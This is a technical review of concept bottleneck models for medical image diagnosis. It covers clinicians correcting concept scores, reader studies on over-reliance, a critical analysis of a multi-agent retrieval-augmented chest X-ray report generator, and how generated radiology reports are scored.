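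When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, the score fell below its starting point once they had corrected more than two. The model's concepts include tumour measurements, percentage changes calculated from them, and flags for changes that cross a threshold. Correcting only some of these can leave one concept indicating that a tumour has grown and another indicating that it has stayed the same size.

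Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, tested a system for skin lesions in which a vision-language model predicts the concepts and a language model uses them, as text, to produce a diagnosis. When they corrected every concept at once, balanced accuracy rose on all three image collections they tested. They argue that clinicians would find words easier to edit than numbers, which is plausible, but no clinician took part in the experiment.

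Correcting a model's concepts can raise its average accuracy while making many of its correct answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding the true concepts raised accuracy on the CUB bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. The corrections fixed 61% of the model's errors but spoiled 10% of its correct answers. Because the model started with more correct answers than errors, it lost about one correct answer for every two it gained. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels so that corrections went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 53.5%. This is good evidence that the real corrections worked through the meaning of the concepts.

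*When Lower Harm Misleads* measures harm and gain on the same corrections, using experts' BI-RADS descriptions. Developers need both figures because a model that ignored every correction would do no harm but also be useless.

### Which finding to ask about first

A busy radiologist might check only one or two concept scores per X-ray. Skirzyński and colleagues express this limit as a budget b, the largest number of concepts a person may correct in one image. When b is small, it matters a great deal which concepts the person corrects.

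The simplest strategy is to ask in random order, which wastes many questions on findings that make no difference. A fixed order, like the one Koh and colleagues used for knees, starts with the concepts that help most on average. A third option is to choose the questions separately for each patient. The table shows how the probability of pneumonia would change if the radiologist answered one question about the patient with the cough.

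| Finding | Score | Probability if absent | Probability if present | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.9 | 41% | 84% | 6.6 points |
| Pleural effusion | 0.2 | 79% | 86% | 2.4 points |
| Air bronchogram | 0.7 | 60% | 87% | 10.5 points |

The last column treats each score as the chance that the finding is present. For the air bronchogram, there is a 30% chance of a drop of 21 points and a 70% chance of a rise of 6, so the expected size of the change is 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 6 = 10.5 points. Asking about the finding whose score is closest to 0.5 would also select the air bronchogram, but asking about the one with the widest range would select consolidation, which the radiologist would probably just confirm, judging by its score.

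Koh and colleagues suggested a similar rule for future work, asking for the concept expected to provide the most information about the particular case. All such rules depend on the scores being well calibrated. In this example, the model scored consolidation wrongly but with high confidence, so a rule based on expected change would have put a different finding first. It would also make sense to move concepts that radiologists often disagree about, such as opacities, down the list.

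The benefit of corrections also depends on whether concepts are scored yes/no or on a graded scale. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that models with yes/no concepts became very accurate once most concepts were correct, but improved slowly over the first few corrections. The difference was largest on photographs of animals. Graded scores may be the better choice for a doctor who only has time to check two concepts.

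### When people make the corrections

The experiments above all used labels from the dataset in place of a doctor's answers. This assumes that the doctor bothers to make corrections and always agrees with whoever labelled the image, neither of which is safe to assume.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had clinicians select the characteristics that explained their diagnosis of a skin lesion. For each pair of clinicians who had seen the same lesion, they scored the overlap between the two selections from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was only 0.28. For example, if one clinician selects three characteristics and another selects four, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 4) = 0.29. Two clinicians correcting the same CBM could therefore enter quite different values.

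Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested corrections by real clinicians in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin lesions with the help of a CBM, and could change any of its 22 concept scores with a slider. Five changed no scores, and the other seven made 93 changes, which affected 32 of the 120 readings.

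The clinicians' changes generally made the concept scores match the labels better, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer, so clinicians were mostly adjusting concepts that had little influence on it. Clinicians who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, a negligible difference with so few participants.

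Clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed a score and 82% of the time when they left the scores alone. The model was right about only 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians who made no changes trusted it too much. But clinicians are more likely to change a score when they already disagree with the diagnosis, which would produce the same gap.

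A much larger experiment tested people without medical training. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The model used six concepts and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

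| Support | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts added 2 to 4 points to the benefit of the answer alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. People used the corrections sensibly, changing 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones in the sparrow task. In the email task, where concepts such as "operational tone" are a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones.

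About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the model's answer alone. This comparison favours corrections, because people who try the controls may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, since excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference for emails. They conclude that corrections help when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. Many radiological findings make the task hard but are not easy to see.

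### Trust without better diagnosis

Seeing the findings might help doctors even if they never correct a score. Reader studies test this by having doctors diagnose cases with and without the explanations. In the largest early study of concept explanations, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose photographs of moles and melanomas in three rounds, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation named characteristics such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" and outlined where they were. The system diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma characteristics, so its explanations described what the diagnosis depended on.

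The clinicians achieved a balanced accuracy of 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time). The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% with the explanations, and their trust in the system rose by 18%. The fixed order of the rounds may have contributed, since people tend to grow more comfortable with a tool as they use it.

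Higher confidence is useful only if the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify it. A doctor who is more certain but no more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

### Whether doctors like the explanations

In many studies, researchers only ask doctors what they think of an explanation. Rafferty and colleagues did this for XpertXAI, their CBM for chest X-rays. The radiologist who mostly gave heatmaps 0 out of 3 also rated three other methods on the same 60 X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy.

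| Method | Type of explanation | Radiologist's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM | Heatmaps | Mostly 0 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Written report | Fairly good on healthy X-rays, often low on cancer, with nodules missed and unrelated conditions added |
| XCBs | Concepts learned without a radiologist | Often 2 or 3 on cancer, lower on healthy X-rays because of false findings |
| XpertXAI | Concepts chosen by a radiologist | 3 on all healthy X-rays and most with cancer |

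The radiologist's only complaint about XpertXAI was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. The gap between XpertXAI and the heatmaps is too large to dismiss, but one person gave all the ratings and could see which type of explanation they were rating. On a healthy X-ray, XpertXAI can also earn a high rating by naming "Unremarkable", which only repeats the diagnosis. Most importantly, the ratings measure whether the named findings suit the X-ray, not whether the diagnosis depended on those findings or whether a doctor would diagnose better after reading them.

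In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, published in July 2026, ten radiologists from eight British institutions judged how far lung cancers had spread, with advice from a simulated AI system. They were more willing to adopt the system when it came with any of the three types of explanation tested, which were highlighted image features, clinical concepts and a general description of the algorithm. The result is a reason to provide some explanation, but it provides little evidence about concepts in particular.

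*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from May 2026, found six studies of concept explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heatmaps.

### Whether doctors diagnose better

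The best evidence that concept explanations can improve diagnosis comes from a second melanoma study. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions each, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with an explanation too. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

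The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found an improvement and the 2024 study did not. The new system was more accurate, the dermatologists had no other tasks to do, and the screen showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident. But the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time, so part of the gain could come from seeing the images again.

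The new system predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics with two parallel heads, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the characteristics in the explanation. The explanations may have helped clinicians simply by drawing their attention to a relevant part of the lesion, so an improvement in diagnosis is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The 2025 study also tracked eye movements. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker, the explanations raised the average number of points they looked at per image from 19.4 to 22.6 when they agreed with the system, and from 24.9 to 28.7 when they disagreed. At about 0.3 seconds per point, this adds roughly one second per image. Explanations might save time in other settings. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, which used Grad-CAM maps, reading time fell by about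 25%, though the radiologists had already read the same images once.

There is less evidence from radiology. The May 2026 review compares studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly and found no more lesions when using them. In another, seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations scored lesions more accurately. The studies differed in design, and seven readers are too few for a firm conclusion. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a larger contrast in work by Prinster and colleagues on X-rays. Radiologists diagnosed more accurately when an explanation pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it referred to typical examples.

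*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans. The explanations compared parts of each scan with learned examples, called prototypes, and did not name concepts. The clinicians felt more confident with these explanations, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Some performed worse with the explanations.

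Findings also differ on which clinicians benefit. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of skin microscopy gained slightly more from the explanations. The 2025 study found no link with years of experience, and the 2025 work on arousal diagnostics cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which only less experienced clinicians benefited. A hospital therefore can't assume that results from specialists will apply to trainees, or the reverse.

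### When the system is wrong

An explanation is most valuable when it helps a doctor notice the system's mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. Average accuracy can hide it, because a system that is usually right gives doctors little wrong advice to accept.

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw only the diagnosis, and with 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 11, so substantial harm remains possible. Concepts helped in the email task by Bogani and colleagues, where people who could see but not change them judged 68% of the misclassified emails correctly, while people who saw only the model's answer judged 55% correctly.

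A displayed score can itself sway clinicians. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested breast cancer advice on 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased trust but also over-reliance, and made diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made the participants slower and more cautious. A concept score such as "consolidation 0.9" could have a similar effect, particularly if it is badly calibrated.

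Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether doctors rely on a system appropriately. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled wrong advice best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In the sparrow task, people who changed concepts were more accurate than people who saw only the model's answer, yet they rated the model lower on one of eight questions about trust. Doctors may also say they distrust a system but follow it anyway.

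Measuring over-reliance requires correct diagnoses to compare against. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that 51 participants appeared to accept wrong advice in 15.6% of readings. The researchers checked the original labels against an independent radiologist standard, dropped 23 ambiguous images and corrected the labels on five of the remaining 27. The rate fell to 7.8%. In some of the apparent mistakes, the AI and the participant had both been right and the label had been wrong.

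A hospital that wants to know whether concept explanations help its doctors should compare how they perform with the explanations and with the same system's diagnoses alone, as *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends. It should randomize the order of the two conditions, confirm the diagnoses independently, include enough wrong predictions to report results for them separately, and record time as well as accuracy. It could also test a screen where doctors enter their own findings before seeing the model's. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues for active checks of this kind, such as asking the doctor why the recommendation might be wrong, because explanations that people only read do little to stop them from deferring to the system.

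## Building a report writer from concepts, retrieval and several agents

Once a CBM has scored the findings and predicted a diagnosis, a language model can turn both into a draft report. *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for chest X-rays classed as pneumonia, Covid-19 or normal. *CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) adds an interface where doctors can change the scores before the system writes the report.

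### From the X-ray to a diagnosis

The classifier follows the 2023 design by Yan and colleagues but uses different encoders. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 20 concepts for each class. When Yan and colleagues used the same kind of question, the answers included "peripheral ground-glass opacities" (hazy patches near the edge of the lung) for Covid-19 and "clear lung fields with no opacities" for a normal X-ray.
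2. CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, divides the image into patches and produces an embedding for each.
3. Mistral Embed, a text model, produces an embedding for each concept.
4. A program calculates the cosine similarity between every patch and every concept.
5. For each concept, the program keeps only the highest similarity found in any patch, a step called max pooling. It then rescales the results to between 0 and 1.
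6. A linear layer turns these scores into a total for each class.

Here is the calculation for the patient with the cough, with invented numbers and only two patches and three concepts.

| | Consolidation | Ground-glass opacities | Clear lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, upper left lung | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Similarity, lower right lung | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Highest similarity | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
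| Rescaled score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight for pneumonia | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Weight for Covid-19 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Weight for normal | −1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Consolidation adds 2.0 to the pneumonia total and clear lungs subtracts 0.5. The totals are 1.5 for pneumonia, 0 for Covid-19 and −0.5 for normal. The softmax formula raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all three results, which gives probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10%.

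Max pooling suits a finding like consolidation, which only has to be present in one place, but not "clear lungs", which has to be true everywhere. In the example, one clear patch was enough to give a patient with pneumonia a score of 0.5 for clear lungs. Yan and colleagues averaged over the patches on most of their datasets. They added the maximum only on their Covid-19 images, where it helped accuracy.

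The rescaling can also mislead. Alam and colleagues don't specify whether they rescale scores within each X-ray, as in the table, or across the whole dataset. If they do it within each X-ray, the best-matching concept always scores 1, even when none of the listed concepts is present.

### From the diagnosis to a report

The rest of the system uses retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such systems into four parts: a knowledge source, a retriever that searches it, a re-ranking step that puts the most relevant results first, and a language model that writes from them. Retrieval gives the language model access to guidelines newer than its training data, and readers can check what it writes against the retrieved documents.

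A retriever can match words or meanings. Keyword search handles exact technical terms well, but a search for "cancer" will miss a document that uses only the word "neoplasm". A search that compares embeddings can find that document because the two words have similar meanings. Many medical systems combine the two methods.

Alam and colleagues retrieve documents using embeddings alone. They collected documents on each disease from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), converted them with an OpenAI embedding model and stored the results in a database. A search returns every document whose similarity to the query reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold that is too low lets in irrelevant text, and one that is too high can return nothing, so the language model has to write without retrieved text.

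Three agents then handle each X-ray in turn:

1. The predicted class activates one of three retrieval agents, for pneumonia, Covid-19 or normal X-rays. Each is a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning in words and taking an action such as running a search.
2. A radiologist agent uses the retrieval agent as a tool. It compares the concepts with the retrieved documents and gives each concept an "influence score" for its relevance and diagnostic importance.
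3. A writer agent receives the influence scores and composes the report.

For the patient with the cough, the pneumonia agent would fetch NIH documents on pneumonia, and the radiologist agent might rate consolidation as highly influential. The writer agent might then write "Consolidation, consistent with pneumonia", followed by general advice on treatment.

Dividing the retrieval by disease makes the whole report depend on the classifier's answer. Other systems divide the work by task. *A Multimodal Multi-Agent Framework for Radiology Report Generation* (Yi, Xiao and Albert, 2025) uses separate agents for retrieval, drafting, visual analysis, refinement and synthesis. *CogRad* (2026) describes a "Scout" that looks for suspicious regions, an "Investigator" that concentrates on them, a "Writer", and a "Verifier" that checks each sentence of the draft against the image and has the system regenerate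 any report with too little support. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between inspecting parts of the anatomy and reasoning about the diagnosis before writing.

These designs can return to the image after an initial reading. In the system by Alam and colleagues, the agents that write the report work from the class, the concepts and the documents, without the X-ray. In principle, this restriction lets a reader trace every statement about the patient back to a concept score, but it also prevents the agents from detecting a wrong score.

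### The interface

In the 2025 version, a doctor uploads an X-ray and sees the predicted class and a list of concepts ranked by the size of their contributions, positive or negative. Each concept has a switch that displays a heatmap of the patches most similar to it. The doctor can edit the scores and then ask for a report, which covers the findings, the diagnosis and relevant guidelines. A drop-down panel displays the agents' reasoning, and a chat agent answers questions about the image, the report or the disease.

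An edit can change more than one sentence of the report. If the radiologist sets consolidation to 0 in the example, the totals become −0.5 for pneumonia, −0.5 for Covid-19 and 1.0 for normal. The probability of a normal X-ray rises to 69%, so the agent for normal X-rays takes over and the report draws on different documents.

It is less clear what a doctor should enter for a finding that is present. The list is sorted by contribution, which is a score multiplied by a weight, and Alam and colleagues don't specify which of the two numbers the doctor edits. Even if it is the score, that score is a rescaled similarity, so 0.7 doesn't mean the finding is 70% likely. It would be easier for doctors to choose "present", "absent" or "unsure" and have the program convert each answer into a typical score, as Koh and colleagues did for their bird models.

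Doctors can also upload their own material, such as a patient's history or a recent guideline, as text, slides, audio or video. The system transcribes recordings and adds everything to the searchable documents. Alam and colleagues write that they have not done formal usability studies in clinics, so there is no evidence yet on whether doctors can use the interface well.

### The missing black-box baseline

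Alam and colleagues tested the classifier on COVID-QU, a collection of 33,920 X-rays: 11,956 of patients with Covid-19, 11,263 of patients with other pneumonia and 10,701 normal. The classifier was 81% accurate, compared with 78% for the best of the four baselines they list, none of which is a network trained end to end on these images.

Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, had already trained 21 ordinary networks on a dataset with the same number of images in each class. The least accurate averaged 89.0% over 15 training runs, and the most accurate averaged 97.0%. The CBM was therefore 8 to 16 percentage points less accurate than these networks on what appear to be the same images.

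The comparison with the paper's own baselines is also doubtful. Three of the four baseline figures (78%, 72% and 78%) match, after rounding, results that Yan and colleagues published in 2023 for the same methods on a smaller dataset with four classes instead of three. If Alam and colleagues took the figures from there, the 3-point advantage comes from comparing results on two different tasks. The fourth baseline, CLIP, has 47% accuracy in Alam and colleagues' table, whereas Yan and colleagues reached 93% by training a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings.

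| Model | Images | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM (Alam and colleagues) | 33,920 | 3 | 81% |
| End-to-end networks (Yang and colleagues) | 33,920 | 3 | 89.0% to 97.0% |
| BioViL embeddings, no concepts (Yan and colleagues) | 21,159 | 4 | 78.1% |
| BioViL with concepts (Yan and colleagues) | 21,159 | 4 | 78.0% |
| CLIP embeddings, no concepts (Yan and colleagues) | 21,159 | 4 | 93.0% |
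| CLIP with concepts (Yan and colleagues) | 21,159 | 4 | 71.9% |

The concept layer lowered accuracy by 21 points with CLIP but hardly at all with BioViL, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. The best model without concepts was 15 points more accurate than the best model with them.

Part of the black-box models' advantage may come from shortcuts. CLIP, a general model, surprisingly beat a model made for chest X-rays by 15 points, possibly because the classes differ in image format as well as in disease. The heatmaps in Yang and colleagues' study often highlighted medical devices, printed text and areas outside the lungs. However, Yang and colleagues report that no patient or source collection appears in both the training and test images, which should limit shortcuts tied to one source.

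A concept layer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yan and colleagues trained models on normal X-rays of young patients and abnormal X-rays of old ones, then reversed the pairing for the test. A classifier on BioViL's embeddings was right only 9.4% of the time, because it had learned to recognise age. With concepts, accuracy rose to 50.7%, which is about what guessing between two answers would achieve.

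To measure the accuracy cost of this system, Alam and colleagues would need to train a linear layer directly on CheXagent's image embeddings, using the same training and test images, which would take little extra work. They would also need to check whether CheXagent had already trained on some of the test images. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) lists several public collections of Covid-19 and pneumonia X-rays in CheXagent's training data, and COVID-QU also combines images from public collections.

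### Do the scores measure the named findings?

The image embeddings come from CheXagent and the text embeddings from Mistral Embed. Comparing them by cosine similarity makes sense only if the two models share an embedding space, and separately trained models generally don't.

The earlier example of cosine similarity shows why. The X-ray's embedding was (3, 4), "consolidation" was (4, 3), and an unrelated phrase was (4, −3), which gave similarities of 0.96 and 0. Suppose a different text model places every phrase a quarter turn counterclockwise from its old position, so that "consolidation" is now (−3, 4) and the unrelated phrase is (3, 4). The two phrases are as similar to each other as before, so the new model compares texts equally well. But the X-ray's similarity to "consolidation" has fallen to 0.28, and its similarity to the unrelated phrase has risen to 1.

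Models like CLIP avoid this problem because their two encoders train together on matching pairs of images and texts. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024) finds useful similarities between separately trained encoders, but notes that their outputs need a transformation before they can be compared by cosine similarity. *ReLATE* (2026) describes the usual remedy of learning one function for images and another for texts, so that matching pairs are close together in a shared format.

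Alam and colleagues don't describe a step that makes the two embeddings comparable. Their formulas give both embeddings the same length, and according to Mistral AI's *Text Embeddings*, Mistral Embed always produces 1,024 numbers. Equal lengths allow the calculation to run even if the numbers aren't comparable. Unless the system includes a step that the paper leaves out, a high score for "consolidation" may be unrelated to whether the image shows consolidation.

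An accuracy of 81% doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random concept vectors can also support accurate predictions. Yan and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect with BioViL, whose accuracy on a set of six chest conditions fell only from 63% to 53% when they asked GPT-4 for irrelevant descriptors instead of useful ones.

Alam and colleagues' two tests of the concepts can't settle it either. In the first, accuracy fell sharply when they removed concepts from the model, starting with those that contributed most. They take this as confirmation that the model predicts from its concepts. It does, but any linear classifier would lose accuracy without its most influential inputs, whatever those inputs were called.

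In the second test, the researchers corrected the concept scores of misclassified X-rays, again starting with those that contributed most, and accuracy rose substantially after three or four corrections. They don't explain where the corrected values came from or mention any concept labels for the images. If they chose values to favour the right class, the improvement was guaranteed. Correcting a score is informative only if someone has checked the X-ray for the finding.

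A developer can check the scores directly by having radiologists label a few hundred X-rays for each concept and calculating each score's AUROC against those labels. A simpler first check needs no new labels, only X-rays that come with reports. If the two encoders are aligned, an X-ray should usually be more similar to its own report than to a report chosen at random. If it is more similar only half the time, the similarities are no better than chance.

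The simplest fix is to use the text encoder that CheXagent's image encoder was trained with. *CheXalign* (2024) describes two versions of CheXagent with different image encoders, both from models trained on pairs of images and texts. Alam and colleagues don't state which version they used. Even with aligned encoders, similarity scores need careful interpretation, because a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that an image and a text are unrelated. In *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025), all the similarities from vision-language models were positive, and earlier work had found high values even for unrelated pairs.

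### How good are the reports?

COVID-QU has no radiologists' reports, so Alam and colleagues used reports written by Dragonfly-Med, a medical vision-language model, as the reference. Five other language models then scored each kind of report from 0 to 1 on five measures. The table gives the averages over the five models.

| Measure | GPT-4 alone | One agent with retrieval | Several agents with retrieval |
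|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Clinical usefulness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The multi-agent system scored higher than the single agent in 23 of 25 comparisons, counting each judge and measure separately. Retrieval by itself helped little, since the single agent with retrieval beat GPT-4 alone only on semantic similarity, by 0.01. One judge, Llama 3.1, gave GPT-4 alone scores at least as high as the multi-agent system's on all five measures, while the other four judges scored it lower.

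In another test, two language models commented on each report, a third combined their comments, and GPT-4o used the result to decide whether the report was clinically valid. The scores were 0.81 for GPT-4 alone, 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for several agents. Alam and colleagues don't give the number of reports or any measure of spread, so the difference could be due to chance.

These scores measure how closely language models agree with one another. If Dragonfly-Med missed a consolidation, a report that correctly mentioned it would lose marks. A correctness score of 0.90 doesn't mean 90% of the reports were right. The classifier chose the wrong class for about 19% of X-rays, so either the judges gave high marks to some reports on the wrong disease, or the reports came mostly from X-rays the classifier got right.

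Alam and colleagues also tested whether reports on the same disease resembled each other. They converted the reports to embeddings and calculated four measures of how well the embeddings form separate groups. The best known is the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a report's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. A report that lies closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score.

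| Measure | Better if | GPT-4 alone | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Higher | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Davies-Bouldin | Lower | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | Higher | 69.94 | 93.99 | 44.78 |
| Dunn | Higher | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The several-agent reports did worst on all four scores. Alam and colleagues argue that this reflects clinical reality, because Covid-19 and pneumonia are biologically similar and their reports should overlap. They add that the reports on normal X-rays remained well separated. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and they could equally have presented tight groups as a success. They could test it by calculating the scores for each pair of classes. If they are right, the several-agent reports should separate normal X-rays from the other two classes as well as the single-agent reports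 do, and do worse only at separating Covid-19 from pneumonia.

Reports aren't good just because they separate into groups by disease. A program could produce perfect groups by printing one paragraph for every patient with pneumonia and another for every patient with Covid-19, but the reports would give the doctor no details specific to the individual patient.

One missing comparison is the same system of agents without the concepts. The three systems differ in retrieval and in the number of agents, so we can't tell from their scores what the concepts add. *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG* (Salmè, Siciliano and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly.

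The other missing comparison is with CheXagent itself, which can both encode images and write reports. Chen and colleagues tested its drafts with four trainee and four senior radiologists. The trainees took an average of 100 seconds to edit a CheXagent draft, compared with 156 seconds to write a report from scratch. The senior radiologists took about as long to edit CheXagent's drafts (80 seconds) as trainees' drafts (83 seconds). The trainees still changed 52.5% of CheXagent's drafts because of their content, for example to correct missing or false findings. A system that adds concepts, retrieval and several agents to CheXagent should at least write better reports than CheXagent alone, and this kind of test with radiologists would show whether it does.

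### Where the link from finding to sentence can break

Even if every concept score were right, a report could still misrepresent the patient, because each later step can introduce an error.

The first risk is that the classifier picks the wrong class. At 81% accuracy, it activates the wrong retrieval agent for about 19 of every 100 X-rays. If it mistakes Covid-19 for pneumonia, the pneumonia agent fetches accurate documents on pneumonia, and the writer agent turns them into a fluent report with no visible sign of the error. The system also has only three classes, so a patient with a collapsed lung will get a report on pneumonia, Covid-19 or a normal chest.

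A developer can measure how much classification errors harm the reports by generating two reports for each test X-ray, one from the predicted class and one from the true class, and having radiologists count the errors in both. The developer can also deliberately give the agents a wrong class with correct concepts to see whether the report mentions the conflict. In use, the system could activate two retrieval agents when the two highest class probabilities are close, such as 45% and 40%, and produce no report when no class fits well.

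The influence scores are a second weak point. The classifier has already calculated how much each concept contributed to the diagnosis, but the writer agent works from scores that a language model assigned after reading about the disease. For the patient with the cough, ground-glass opacities contributed nothing to the diagnosis of pneumonia. If a retrieved document describes them as typical of viral pneumonia, the radiologist agent might still give them an influence score of 0.8, and the report would name them as a main reason for the diagnosis, which would sound plausible but not be faithful to the classifier's calculation.

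A developer can compare the two rankings of the concepts for each X-ray, and run the radiologist agent ten times on the same input to see whether its scores change. A stricter check is to set one concept to 0, keep the class fixed and generate the report again. If the report still mentions the finding, that mention didn't depend on the concept's score. The simplest solution is for an ordinary program to pass the classifier's contributions to the writer agent unchanged, and to use the language model only for wording.

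The agents can also turn general statements from the documents into claims about the patient. After retrieving a document on how Covid-19 usually affects both lungs, they might write "opacities in both lungs" for a patient with opacities in only one. Claims about side, size and position are especially suspect in this system. Max pooling discards the position of each finding before the scores reach the agents, so a phrase like "in the right lower lobe" can't come from the concept scores.

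One check requires the writer agent to label every sentence with its source, either a concept score or a document. A program can then remove any sentence about the patient's X-ray that lacks a sufficiently high concept score, and print general information under a separate heading. A second check keeps the class and documents the same but substitutes a different patient's concept scores. Sentences that don't change contain nothing specific to either patient. A verifier like the one in *CogRad* compares each sentence with the image itself, although it can make mistakes too.

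Uploaded files can affect the report without passing through the classifier. Suppose a patient's history mentions pneumonia last winter. The agents can search this file, and the report might present the old pneumonia as a current finding. The history may still be useful to the doctor, so the system could generate the report with and without the file and highlight every sentence that differs. The doctor could then see which statements came from the file and which from the X-ray.

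## Testing whether concepts make reports more accurate

Several research groups have given clinical concepts to report-generating models and measured the effect. Whether the concepts seem to help depends partly on the choice of score, because some common scores barely change when a report contains a clinical error.

### How to score a report

Most studies score a generated report by comparing it with the one a radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU-1 is the share of words in the generated report that also occur in the radiologist's, with a penalty for very short reports. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both reports.

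Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion."

| Generated sentence | Words that match | Same disease? | Clinically right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a small right pleural effusion. | 6 of 7 | Yes | No, wrong side |
| There is no left pleural effusion. | 5 of 6 | No | No |
| A little fluid surrounds the left lung. | 2 of 7 | Yes | Yes |

The two wrong sentences share far more words with the radiologist's sentence than the right one does. The first has a BLEU-4 of 0.49, which is high, but a doctor who relied on it might drain the wrong side of the chest.

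CheXbert F1 measures whether two reports name the same conditions. CheXbert is a language model that checks a report for 14 labels, including pleural effusion, support devices (tubes, lines and pacemakers) and "no finding". Researchers run it on both reports and calculate F1 from the labels. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so common conditions count more, while macro-F1 averages the labels' separate scores. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an effusion and two have a fracture. If a system reports 32 of the effusions, wrongly reports eight others and misses both fractures, its F1 is 0.80 for effusions and 0 for fractures. Its micro-F1 is 0.78 and its macro-F1 is 0.40.

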